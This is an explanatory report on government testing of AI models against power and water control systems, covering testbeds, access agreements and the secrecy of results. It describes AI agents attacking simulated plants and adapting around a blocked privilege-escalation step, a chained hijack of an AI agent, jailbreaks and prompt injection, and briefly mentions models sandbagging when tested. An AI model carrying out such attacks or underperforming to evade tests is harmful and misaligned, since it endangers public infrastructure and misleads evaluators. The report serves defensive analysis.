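# Government and Classified Testing of AI Against Critical Infrastructure

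## What it means for a government to test AI against industrial equipment

Power stations, waterworks, pipelines and factories run on computers that measure and adjust physical processes. Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom now test AI models against those computers to find out whether a model could help an attacker stop a pump or open a circuit breaker, and whether it could also help the plant's defenders. They also test the AI that operators are starting to install in plants, since an attacker might deceive it. Some of the results are public. Agencies and companies keep others private, because they are classified or for other reasons, so outsiders have to judge the work without seeing them.

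### Inside a water treatment plant

Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), as opposed to information technology (IT), such as an office's email and payroll systems. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic unit of OT as the control loop, which consists of a sensor, a controller and a device that acts on the physical world.

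In a plant that keeps a town's storage tank full, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the same control program over and over. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level the operator wants, and switches the pump on or off. The level changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. According to NIST, one cycle of such a loop can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. An operator monitors the process on a screen, called the human-machine interface, and can change the set point there. If the tanks and pumping stations are miles apart, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects their readings by radio, cable or telephone line, so that one control room can run them all. The controllers, screens and networks together make up an industrial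 control system.

An intruder can interfere at several points in this loop. If he raises the set point, the controller will overfill the tank even though it is working as designed. If he falsifies the sensor reading, both the controller and the operator will respond to a false water level. He may also be able to turn the pump off from the operator's screen.

Attackers have already had effects of this sort without, as far as anyone has reported, much help from AI. Zachary Tudor, who directs national security work at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal energy laboratory, described two cases to a congressional committee (*Testimony of Mr. Zachary Tudor*, 2025). In 2023, Iranian state hackers shut down a pump on a drinking water supply line near Pittsburgh, though customers still had water. In 2024, Russian-linked groups made a tank overflow at a Texas water facility. In July 2026, a cyberattack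 targeted the operational technology (OT) of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to state officials. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how an operator in the town of Braham came in on a Monday and found the treatment plant's pump not working.

Office IT security teams usually protect the confidentiality of data first, then its integrity, then its availability. For OT, NIST gives the order as safety, availability, integrity and confidentiality. Locking a user out of a laptop after several wrong passwords is sensible, but locking a plant operator out of a control screen during a chemical leak could get someone hurt. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

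Plant operators also can't take equipment offline as easily as an office can restart a server. They often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and both they and the vendor need to test a software update thoroughly before installing it. The equipment also stays in service far longer. NIST gives a typical life of three to five years for IT components and 10 to 15 for OT, with some systems passing 20, while Tudor says industrial control systems often last 30 to 40. Many older machines lack encryption or password protection, and vendors no longer issue patches for some of them. A flaw in a controller can therefore stay unpatched for years after someone finds it, which is one of the main arguments for keeping some test results secret.

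OT used to be hard to reach because it was isolated from other networks. Plants have since adopted ordinary Ethernet and internet protocols, partly to let managers see production data and engineers work remotely. Many of the attacks Tudor lists began in the office network and spread from there. Even so, he says an attack on the specialised control systems themselves usually takes significant resources and months or years of preparation. An attacker has to learn the equipment and the physical process it controls.

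Much of the worry about AI is that a model could supply that knowledge. *AI in the Breach*, a 2026 report by the security firm Dragos, describes an intruder with no evident OT expertise who used commercial AI models against a Mexican water utility. According to the report, Anthropic's Claude identified a gateway towards the OT on its own and ran a password attack on it, which failed.

### Three experiments that share a name

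"AI testing" can mean testing AI used to attack industrial equipment, AI used to defend it, or AI installed in it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* (AI-FORTS) programme has a pillar for each: Secure From AI, Secure With AI and Secure AI.

In an attack test, researchers give a model a target and a goal, such as stopping a pump, and record how far it gets. The target is either a testbed, which is real or simulated industrial equipment that they can risk breaking, or a cyber range, which is an isolated practice network where they score attacks. Because a language model only produces text, they also build a scaffold, software that turns the model's output into commands on the network. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement of a testbed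 called Stormbreaker, lists the instructions, prompts, tools and target environment alongside the model as things that affect performance. A success therefore proves that the attack is possible under the test's conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold.

In a defence test, the model has to spot an intrusion, work out where it started, or find weak points before an enemy does. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) and Sandia National Laboratories, for instance, have a tool that uses language models to help grid operators see when and where an attack is happening. This kind of test needs to count false alarms as well as successes. A tool that catches every attack but raises false alarms all day may leave a plant worse off, because it wears out the operators and can lead them to shut equipment down unnecessarily.

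Attack and defence are hard to separate in practice. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an agent on Claude that rebuilds known cyberattacks and runs them so that defenders can check whether their fixes hold. The laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that the agent handled an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant in three hours, a job that would usually take weeks. The laboratory fairly describes the purpose as defensive, but someone worried about misuse could read the same run as an attack test, since the agent did attack the simulated plant. It would be a limited one. The agent started from a written account of an existing attack, so the run is not evidence that the model could have devised one.

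In a test of installed AI, the AI is the target rather than the attacker. Operators use machine learning to predict when a pump will fail or to flag odd readings, and some newer controllers run small models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places these predictive models mostly close to the equipment and large language models mostly on the business network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with the NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and six other agencies. Testers might feed a model false sensor data, or hide instructions in text it will read (prompt injection), then check whether it gives bad advice or leaks information. The U.S. Department of Energy introduced Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's platform for such tests in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National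 Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

Installed AI can also fail without an attacker. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, describes an Idaho programme concerned partly with hallucination, where a model recommends a plausible but wrong action to a grid operator.

A result from one of these experiments is weak evidence about the others. A model that fails at every attack it attempts could still be easy to fool in a control room. The word "safety" can also cause confusion. In CISA's guidance, "safety" on its own always means functional safety, that is, whether the physical plant can harm people or property, while AI researchers often use the word for the model's behaviour.

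### Why this falls to governments

Attack tests are too risky to run on a working waterworks, so testers need realistic equipment that no town depends on. Governments own a good deal of it. Idaho National Laboratory has an 890-square-mile desert site with its own test grid, which Huffman says can handle up to 138 kilovolts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory manages model plants for CISA, including the water plant used in the Claude experiment.

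Governments also know things about attackers that they do not share. Idaho National Laboratory's *Operational Technology Cybersecurity* page advertises "intel-informed threat analysis", and a capabilities catalogue from the laboratory lists the intelligence community among its sponsors. With that knowledge, testers can copy the methods of a particular foreign intelligence service instead of guessing at them. They need security clearances to use it and approved rooms to discuss it in. The catalogue lists both classified and unclassified laboratories.

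Cost is also a factor. Pacific Northwest says that rebuilding one sophisticated attack by hand can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that a company that has paid for this has little reason to share the details with other potential targets. Tudor claims more broadly that the national laboratories do work that industry and academia "cannot, will not, or should not perform". He was speaking for one of those laboratories, which calls for some skepticism, but only a little, because Anthropic gives a similar account from the industry side. It writes in *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* that it supplied the model, that Pacific Northwest supplied the expertise and the physical equipment, and that neither could have run the experiment alone.

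The main thing governments lack is the models. Private companies build the most capable ones and hold them, sometimes for months, before anyone else can use them. An agency that wants to test a model before its release therefore needs the developer to grant access, which is why the US testing centre, CAISI, signs agreements with companies. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* covers those signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This arrangement is awkward because the examiner depends on the cooperation of the companies it examines.

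Several bodies share the work, and no single one has everything that a test needs.

| Body | Country | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | US | Funding, programmes such as AI-FORTS, and the national laboratories |
| National laboratories (Idaho, Pacific Northwest, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia) | US | Testbeds, control engineers, cleared staff |
| CISA | US | Sponsorship of the model plants that Pacific Northwest helps run; guidance for plant operators |
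| CAISI | US | Testing agreements with developers; AI evaluation |
| TRAINS Taskforce | US | Specialists from several departments, under CAISI's chairmanship |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US | Signals intelligence; protection of national security systems |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK | Tests of advanced AI models |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | UK | Threat knowledge, as part of the intelligence agency GCHQ; advice to operators |
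| AI developers | Mostly US | The models, and technical help in using them |

NIST now lists CAISI, one of its centers, under a new name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) draws on the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use.

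### What a test finds, and who may see it

If an AI agent attacks the pump controller ten times and gets in three times, that score is a capability finding, a result about what the model can do. If it got in through a programming error that nobody had reported before, the error is a vulnerability finding, a flaw in a specific product. Some programmes exist to produce vulnerability findings, with or without AI. In CyTRICS, for example, Idaho and other national laboratories examine energy-sector hardware and software for weaknesses. Stormbreaker, by contrast, has a mode that makes a scenario harder and harder until the model fails, and the point of failure is a capability finding.

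The case for secrecy is much stronger for the flaw than for the score. Anyone who learns of the flaw can try to exploit it at every plant with the same controller until the owners patch or shield the device. Only the manufacturer and those owners need to know about it, and an agency can tell them privately. The score is far less useful to an attacker. He could use it to see which model is worth trying, but if that model is on sale he could find out for himself. More people also have a use for the score, including utilities planning their defences, legislators and other AI developers.

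A finding about an AI model's capabilities can go out of date within months, at least as a measure of what the best models can do, while a flaw in a controller may last as long as the controller. Pacific Northwest ran its experiment in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, and by the time Anthropic wrote up the results, it no longer counted that model among its most advanced.

A single test can produce both a publishable score and sensitive details. A score of three successes in ten attempts is fairly harmless, but a complete log of the successful runs, with every command, comes close to a set of instructions even if each flaw in it is already known. An agency that wanted to publish what it could would have to release the score and withhold the log. This is harder to do with tests of installed AI, since the result is often a weakness in a product that a utility is currently using.

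Three kinds of restriction can keep a finding from the public. The state may classify it, which limits it to people with a clearance and a need to know. It may be protected unclassified information, which law or agency rules keep from release; details of how a particular utility defends itself are a likely example. Or it may be commercially confidential, because a developer shared an unreleased model, or a manufacturer shared its controller, on condition that the agency keep the results private. All three can apply to a single test, such as one in which an agency uses secret intelligence and an unreleased model to attack a copy of a real utility's network. Declassifying the intelligence would then not be enough to make the result public, because the protections on the utility's details and the developer's contract would still apply.

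An agency can also decline to publish results that no rule requires it to keep secret, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether such a rule applies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. That alone does not establish whether CAISI was required to keep its results secret.

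## The agreements that give government laboratories access to AI models

A national laboratory that wants to test a model already on sale can open an account like any other customer. It needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, or a version without its usual safeguards, and the two sides set out the conditions in an agreement. The developer then gives the testers a login to its servers or supplies a copy of the model to run inside a secure government facility. After the attacks, the testers tell the developer what they found. If the developer changes its safeguards in response, it may send the testers a new version for further testing.

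The conditions of access matter to anyone reading the results because they determine which version of the model the testers had, what they could do with it, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

### The legal instruments

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together, usually without making it enforceable in court. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed one with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes both as setting up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. A memorandum can be agreed quickly because it can leave questions about money and patents for later, but it gives the tester little recourse if the company changes its mind.

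A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is more formal. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, with or without reimbursement, but it can't give the company money. The company can contribute all of those things and money too. A developer could therefore pay for part of the research on its own model, or supply only the model and some engineers' time.

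If the company's employees alone make an invention, the company may keep the title, and it normally grants the government a free and irrevocable licence. If a laboratory employee helps make the invention, the laboratory may license or assign the patent to the company, and it must offer the company the option of an exclusive licence in a field they agreed on beforehand. The government keeps the right to use the invention. In AI testing, likely inventions include a better scaffold and a new tool for detecting intrusions.

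The statute has separate rules for information that the company brings and information that the project produces. A laboratory may not disclose the company's trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and this ban has no end date. It may also withhold project results for up to five years after producing them, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but only if the results would count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. At laboratories run by contractors, which include most of the Energy Department's, the agency decides whether to withhold results. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend this protection to a total of up to 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that could take that long to reach the market.

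These rules do not fit test scores well. A developer could argue that a poor score for an unreleased model is confidential commercial information because competitors would want to know it. The 30-year extension is harder to justify, because nobody brings a score to market and a finding about a model's capabilities loses most of its value within five years. The statute allows laboratories to withhold results but does not require them to, so a laboratory that keeps a CRADA result private has either chosen to or promised the company that it would.

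CAISI has a working CRADA with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The partnership began in February 2025 and released its first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and announced that the best got about 67% right, but it keeps the test data private so that models can't learn the answers. It would not give details of its other work with CAISI. Chemistry with possible weapons uses is about as sensitive as attacks on waterworks, so the example suggests that a CRADA need not prevent a company from publishing scores. Before that, in June, the administration stopped CAISI from releasing its own model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

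A company or another government agency can hire a national laboratory by paying the full cost of the work. The Energy Department now calls these arrangements strategic partnership projects (formerly "work for others"). A developer that hired a laboratory this way would be paying for the tests of its own models, and the laboratory might hope for repeat business. OpenAI, which pays private assessors to test its models, says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, though an assessor may still want to stay on good terms with the company.

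A nondisclosure agreement, or a confidentiality clause in another agreement, limits what testers may disclose. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with private assessors. The assessor needs written approval before publishing, and confidential information includes the contract's terms and any output from an unreleased model. One extract lifts most restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, and lifts them immediately for academic work on a version already on general release. A government agency may have negotiated better terms, but the extracts give some idea of what a developer asks for.

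NIST also uses a data transfer agreement for ARIA, a separate evaluation programme. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* rules out using the tests for oversight, reporting or certification. A developer that signs the agreement is taking part in research, and a good result does not count as official approval of its model.

### The nuclear precedent

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is an early example of a developer supplying a model for secret testing. Starting in April 2024, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot would run until February 2025 and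 include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

NNSA couldn't share classified material about weapons with Anthropic, which in turn had to protect its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than, say, nuclear medicine, and classified the list at a level that allowed the company's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked that the classifier had labelled them correctly.

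The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, because the missed prompts were 5.2% of the harmful ones and 3.8% of the total. The test for false alarms therefore used fairly few harmless prompts. In real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, Anthropic found false alarms, including some in conversations about news from the Middle East. It corrected these by adding a step that reviews several flagged conversations together.

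A laboratory could do the same for industrial control systems. It would test a model in secret and then give the developer a list of warning signs, such as questions about disabling a certain type of safety controller, without saying which attacks had worked. This might well improve the developer's safeguards, but it would be less useful to a utility trying to judge the threat. Anthropic's account gives accuracy figures for the classifier but no estimate of how much Claude could have helped a weapons builder.

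### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not break these down by company or subject, so the total is not evidence that CAISI has tested any model on industrial equipment.

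Within six days of the announcement, the Commerce Department had removed details of the three new agreements from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the old link led to an error page and later to CAISI's site. The reason for the removal was unclear, and the department did not immediately reply to her questions. The removal probably hid little, since NIST's site has an announcement of the agreements and NIST also emailed the text. But that announcement is a summary and omits much of what an outsider would need to interpret a score.

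The agreements are voluntary. Transformer notes that neither the AI companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to CAISI. A newer arrangement, also voluntary, gives the government up to 30 days with the most cyber-capable models before their first release to selected partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the terms of this arrangement.

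The TRAINS Taskforce combines CAISI's access to AI models with other agencies' engineers and industrial equipment. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates the taskforce's founding to 20 November 2024. The first members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

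NIST lists critical infrastructure among the taskforce's subjects, separately from cybersecurity. Members are meant to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. CAISI's agreements with developers allow evaluators from other agencies to take part in the testing, so an engineer from a national laboratory could work on an unreleased model without the laboratory negotiating its own contract. NIST has not said how often this happens, and the inclusion of infrastructure in the taskforce's remit doesn't show that it has tested a model against a plant.

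Laboratories can also deal directly with developers, as Pacific Northwest did for its water plant experiment. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission may make this more common. It aims to speed up research by combining the laboratories' expertise and scientific tools with models from AI companies, including Anthropic. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* traces the wider push for such partnerships to the 2025 AI Action Plan and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

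Genesis is mainly a programme for doing science with AI, so it may not give a laboratory everything an attack test requires. For example, permission to use a model for materials research might not include permission to remove its safeguards or publish successful attacks. Genesis could also make a laboratory dependent on a company whose models it may later have to assess. But staff who use a model every day should get better at building scaffolds for it, which would make their tests less likely to underestimate the model's abilities.

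### How the terms can bias a result

NIST has disclosed some of the terms of CAISI's agreements and not others.

| Term | What NIST has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Access before release | Included, with no minimum period given |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Place of testing | The agreements support testing in classified environments |
| Logging of the testers' work | Nothing |
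| Time allowed for a test | Nothing |
| Developer's right to review publications | Nothing |

Testing a model before release leaves time to fix its safeguards, but the developer may keep training the model afterwards, in which case the test score would probably understate the released model's capabilities. Testing a model after release avoids this problem but does not measure stronger models that the developer has not yet released.

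Access can also lapse. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to several models in 2025, but ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the company withheld a model it launched on 1 September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. Until such a review, the institute's latest results would describe an older model, and readers could easily mistake them for the current state of the art.

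Test scores depend heavily on whether the model's safeguards are on. A model with safeguards on may fail to stop a pump because it refused to try, in which case the test measured the safeguards rather than the model's ability. With safeguards off, the score is closer to the model's full ability. That score overstates what a criminal with an ordinary account could do, but it is a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). A useful report would give both scores.

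In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it gave government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with live scores from its classifiers and internal documents on how the safeguards worked. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts while the UK institute looked for ways to get biological weapons advice out of its models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that this helped the testers find failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. UK AISI confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

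Where the model runs can raise or lower its score. Through a remote interface, testers can get a new version as soon as the developer makes it available, but they can't send classified attack plans to a company's ordinary servers. If they have to use weaker, public methods instead, the model may do worse than it would if a hostile intelligence service were using it. Inside a classified facility, testers can use those plans, but updating the model may take longer. An isolated facility may also prevent the model from looking up a controller's manual online, which a real intruder's model could do.

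Giving a model internet access during a test of hacking ability is risky because the model may attack something outside the test. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, as well as its rules on isolation and monitoring. Tighter rules would make testing safer but could also lower the models' scores.

If a developer records every prompt, an agency may hold back its best attacks, and the score will be too low. The developer might also train its next model on those prompts, even by accident. That model would do better on the same test without being better at attacking a real plant, or would learn to refuse those particular requests and few others. OpenAI has let some private assessors work without the company keeping their data. In March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, CAISI began working with the nonprofit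 OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

Testers also benefit from seeing the developer's records, especially the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI has given several assessors direct access to it, partly so that they can spot sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. Without that access, testers may have trouble telling whether a model that fails to open a circuit breaker is unable to do it or is sandbagging.

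More time generally means a higher score. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, is an example. The testers found two flaws and at first thought neither was useful to an attacker. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. If they had stopped a little earlier, they would have reported the product as safer than it was. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The company concludes from this and its UK work that continuing cooperation can achieve more than a single test before launch.

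Testers also need enough staff to use the time they get. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have had too few people or too little time, or the companies may have left out flaws it found.

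A developer's right to review publications can affect which scores become public, though not the scores themselves. OpenAI reviews private assessors' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several for publication. It is not publicly known whether the five companies have a similar right over CAISI's work. When CAISI's tests of OpenAI and Anthropic systems came to light in September 2025, the details came from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is three short paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' blog posts. Those posts are fairly candid about what went wrong, but the companies had already fixed most of the flaws described or used them to improve their safeguards. A company has less reason to write about a flaw that it can't fix, so such accounts will tend to make the models look safer than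 the full results would.

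## How US national laboratories test AI on power and water control systems

The Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) pays for much of the laboratories' public work on AI and control systems. The department's *CESER Appoints Director Committed to Strengthening and Securing the U.S. Energy Sector* (2026) lists the director's duties as hardening critical infrastructure, improving emergency preparedness and working with states, local governments and companies. CESER runs the AI-FORTS programme, and laboratory staff carry out its projects, often with utilities, equipment makers and universities.

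The department was concerned about AI well before AI-FORTS. In 2024, according to MeriTalk, it listed four risks to the energy sector: accidental AI failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and tampering with the software AI depends on. Only hostile use requires a test in which the model acts as the attacker. At least six programmes test AI on industrial systems or are building the means to, and in three of them the AI is the target.

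| Programme | Laboratory | Part the AI plays | Equipment | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Pacific Northwest | Attacker, to help defenders | Model water plant | Time to rebuild a known attack |
| Stormbreaker | Lawrence Livermore | Attacker or defender | Power system and OT test environments | Effect of changing the setup; point of failure |
| Cyber-GOAT | Rockies | Attacker, to help defenders | OT environments | Not disclosed |
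| Mjölnir | Lawrence Livermore | Target | AI models that users upload | Errors, leaks, performance under attack |
| TAIGR | Idaho | Target | Full-scale test grid | Methods in development in August 2025 |
| STAISYS | Sandia | Target | Emulated energy systems | Effects of attacks, with their uncertainty |

ALOHA's developers have given rough figures for what a model did, but nobody appears to have published scores from the other five.

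### ALOHA and the model water plant

ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation) is the agent that Pacific Northwest built on Claude. Loc Truong, a data scientist, leads the project. The laboratory funded it from its own research investment in generative AI.

After an attack on one organisation, defenders elsewhere usually get a written description of it. To test whether their own protections would stop the same attack, someone has to turn that description into working commands. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says a complex attack might involve 20 tactics and 100 steps. Caldera, free software from the nonprofit MITRE, automates part of this work, but people still have to enter many settings by hand and fix the errors that come up each time they run the attack.

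With ALOHA, which works alongside Caldera, the defender describes the attack in plain English. Claude works out the steps and carries them out, partly with tools the researchers had written to help it act on a network. If a step fails, ALOHA generates its own fix. It then runs the rebuilt attack against the target in an isolated, offline environment. The defenders strengthen whatever failed, and ALOHA attacks again.

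The water plant is one of several model facilities that the laboratory has built for such exercises, including a dam, a seaport, a wastewater plant and a freight railway. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes the water plant as a scale model with real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and programmable logic controllers. It uses air in place of a full-size plant's ozone and LEDs in place of its ultraviolet lamps. Much as in a real plant, a tank can overflow, the treatment mixture can be wrong, or the operators can lose track of what the plant is doing.

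Neither the laboratory nor Anthropic has said whether ALOHA caused any of these. This is a large omission for anyone interested in attacks on water systems, because an intruder can take over many computers in a waterworks without affecting the water. The hundred-odd steps could have ended at an operator's workstation or at a pump.

The one step they describe went wrong. The attack involved giving an ordinary user's account greater privileges, and the researchers had written a tool to bypass the Windows feature that guards against this. Anthropic says the tool was unreliable and that, after receiving a report of a failed attempt, Claude switched to another known method and reached its goal. Truong explained the failure a little differently in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. He said a network fault had prevented ALOHA from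 downloading a file the step required, so it went back to the written description and found a way to do without the file. These are probably descriptions of the same incident.

A fixed script would have stopped there, so this is decent evidence that Claude could adapt. But the obstacle was in Windows, which runs on ordinary office computers, and Claude switched to a known method. A controller that rejected its commands might have been harder to get around, because less has been written about industrial equipment and a wrong guess can trip a safety system.

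### What the three-hour figure measures

Anthropic says the laboratory estimates that ALOHA took three hours to reconstruct the attack. In its own announcement, the laboratory says that defending against the attack took three hours, while SIGNAL Media writes that ALOHA completed attack sequences in that time. These are different tasks, and defending a plant also includes changing its protections and checking that they work. Anthropic's version is the most cautious of the three, and it fits the laboratory's comparison with the weeks that reconstruction normally takes.

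The "weeks" are also an estimate. Neither organisation mentions timing a human team on the same attack. If one specialist would have needed two 40-hour weeks, ALOHA was about 27 times faster. If four specialists would have needed six weeks, ALOHA replaced 960 hours of work with three, a factor of 320. It's also unclear whether the three hours include the time the researchers spent writing tools for Claude. Leaving that time out would be reasonable for a laboratory that regularly rebuilds attacks, since it could reuse the tools, but less so for someone planning a single attack.

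Kristopher Willis, a cybersecurity researcher on the project, gave SIGNAL Media another comparison. A few years ago, someone leaked the 30-to-40-page instruction manual of Conti, a Russia-based ransomware operation. Some of the commands in the English translation were wrong. Willis said that a person had taken 20 to 30 days to turn the manual into working attacks, and that ALOHA could do it in about an hour. This comparison is somewhat better because someone did the job by hand, but Conti's ransomware encrypts victims' files rather than attacking industrial controllers.

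The most important missing figure is the failure rate. Anthropic mentions "one of the runs", so there was more than one, but neither Anthropic nor the laboratory says how many there were, what share succeeded or how often a person stepped in. The laboratory says ALOHA automates "almost the entire process" under human guidance, which could mean anything from a single instruction at the start to an expert watching throughout.

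Failures would limit ALOHA's usefulness to attackers more than to defenders. If it succeeded in one run out of ten, it would still save defenders a great deal of work, because they can rerun it offline and keep the attempt that works. But a criminal would find it hard to rely on in a real waterworks, where the first failed attempt may set off an alarm and end his access.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only version of Claude publicly linked to the experiment. Truong told SIGNAL Media that his team follows new model releases and updates ALOHA's tools to take advantage of them. The team has therefore probably tried stronger models since, but no results from them appear to be public.

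The team wants to use ALOHA to check software patches. It would take evidence that a flaw exists, build a working attack on it and test whether the patch stops the attack. Willis said they might also have it write the patches. So far, ALOHA has started from an account of something an attacker had already done. The planned work would start from a flaw that perhaps nobody has exploited yet, so success would be much stronger evidence of offensive ability.

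Outsiders could answer some of these questions if they had the software. Truong would like to release ALOHA as open source, but Willis was "reluctant to say" that this would happen, because the laboratory's commercialisation office has to approve a release and the researchers have to show that the software is safe. A release would let universities and utilities measure the failure rate on their own equipment. It would also give attackers a tool for turning incident reports into working attacks, which is a better reason for caution than the need for approval.

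### Stormbreaker's two methods

CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker in July 2026. They built it because ordinary benchmarks give different models the same fixed set of problems in the same setup. This is a fair way to compare models, but the U.S. Department of Energy says it can fail to predict how an AI system will perform in an operational setting that keeps changing.

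The method it calls configuration transfer is a controlled experiment in which testers change one or more parts of the setup and measure the difference. Suppose a model has to open a circuit breaker in a simulated substation. With general-purpose network tools, it succeeds in 4 runs out of 20. The testers then add only a tool that translates its requests into the language the substation's equipment uses, and it succeeds in 15. Most of the danger in this example comes from the tool, so an agency might do more good by watching who is building such tools than by restricting the model. The testers could then try the same setup on a substation with another manufacturer's equipment. If the model succeeds in only 5 runs there, its skill doesn't carry over well.

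An experiment like this would have helped with ALOHA. Claude had tools written by Pacific Northwest's specialists, and there is no published run without those tools, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result was due to Claude rather than the specialists.

In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. They might start with a pump whose controller has no password. Next they add a password, then put the controller on a separate network, then add a monitoring system that disconnects intruders. If the model gets past everything except the monitoring, that is its limit in this scenario, and a utility knows to buy monitoring first.

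Such a limit is more reliable when it is based on more runs. If the model's true success rate against the monitoring system is 30%, it will fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and testers who stopped there would think the plant was safe. With ten runs, the chance of that mistake falls below 3%. The limit also depends on the order of the obstacles. A model that can't get past the separate network never reaches the monitoring system, which it might have beaten easily.

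The department says operators can use Stormbreaker to learn how well AI supports defensive work and how an adversary could use AI. It invites utilities, grid operators, technology companies and other laboratories to ask for demonstrations or propose collaborations. It has not named the models Stormbreaker has tested. A utility that tried Stormbreaker on a copy of its own network would also have good reason to keep the results private.

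### Testing the AI that utilities install

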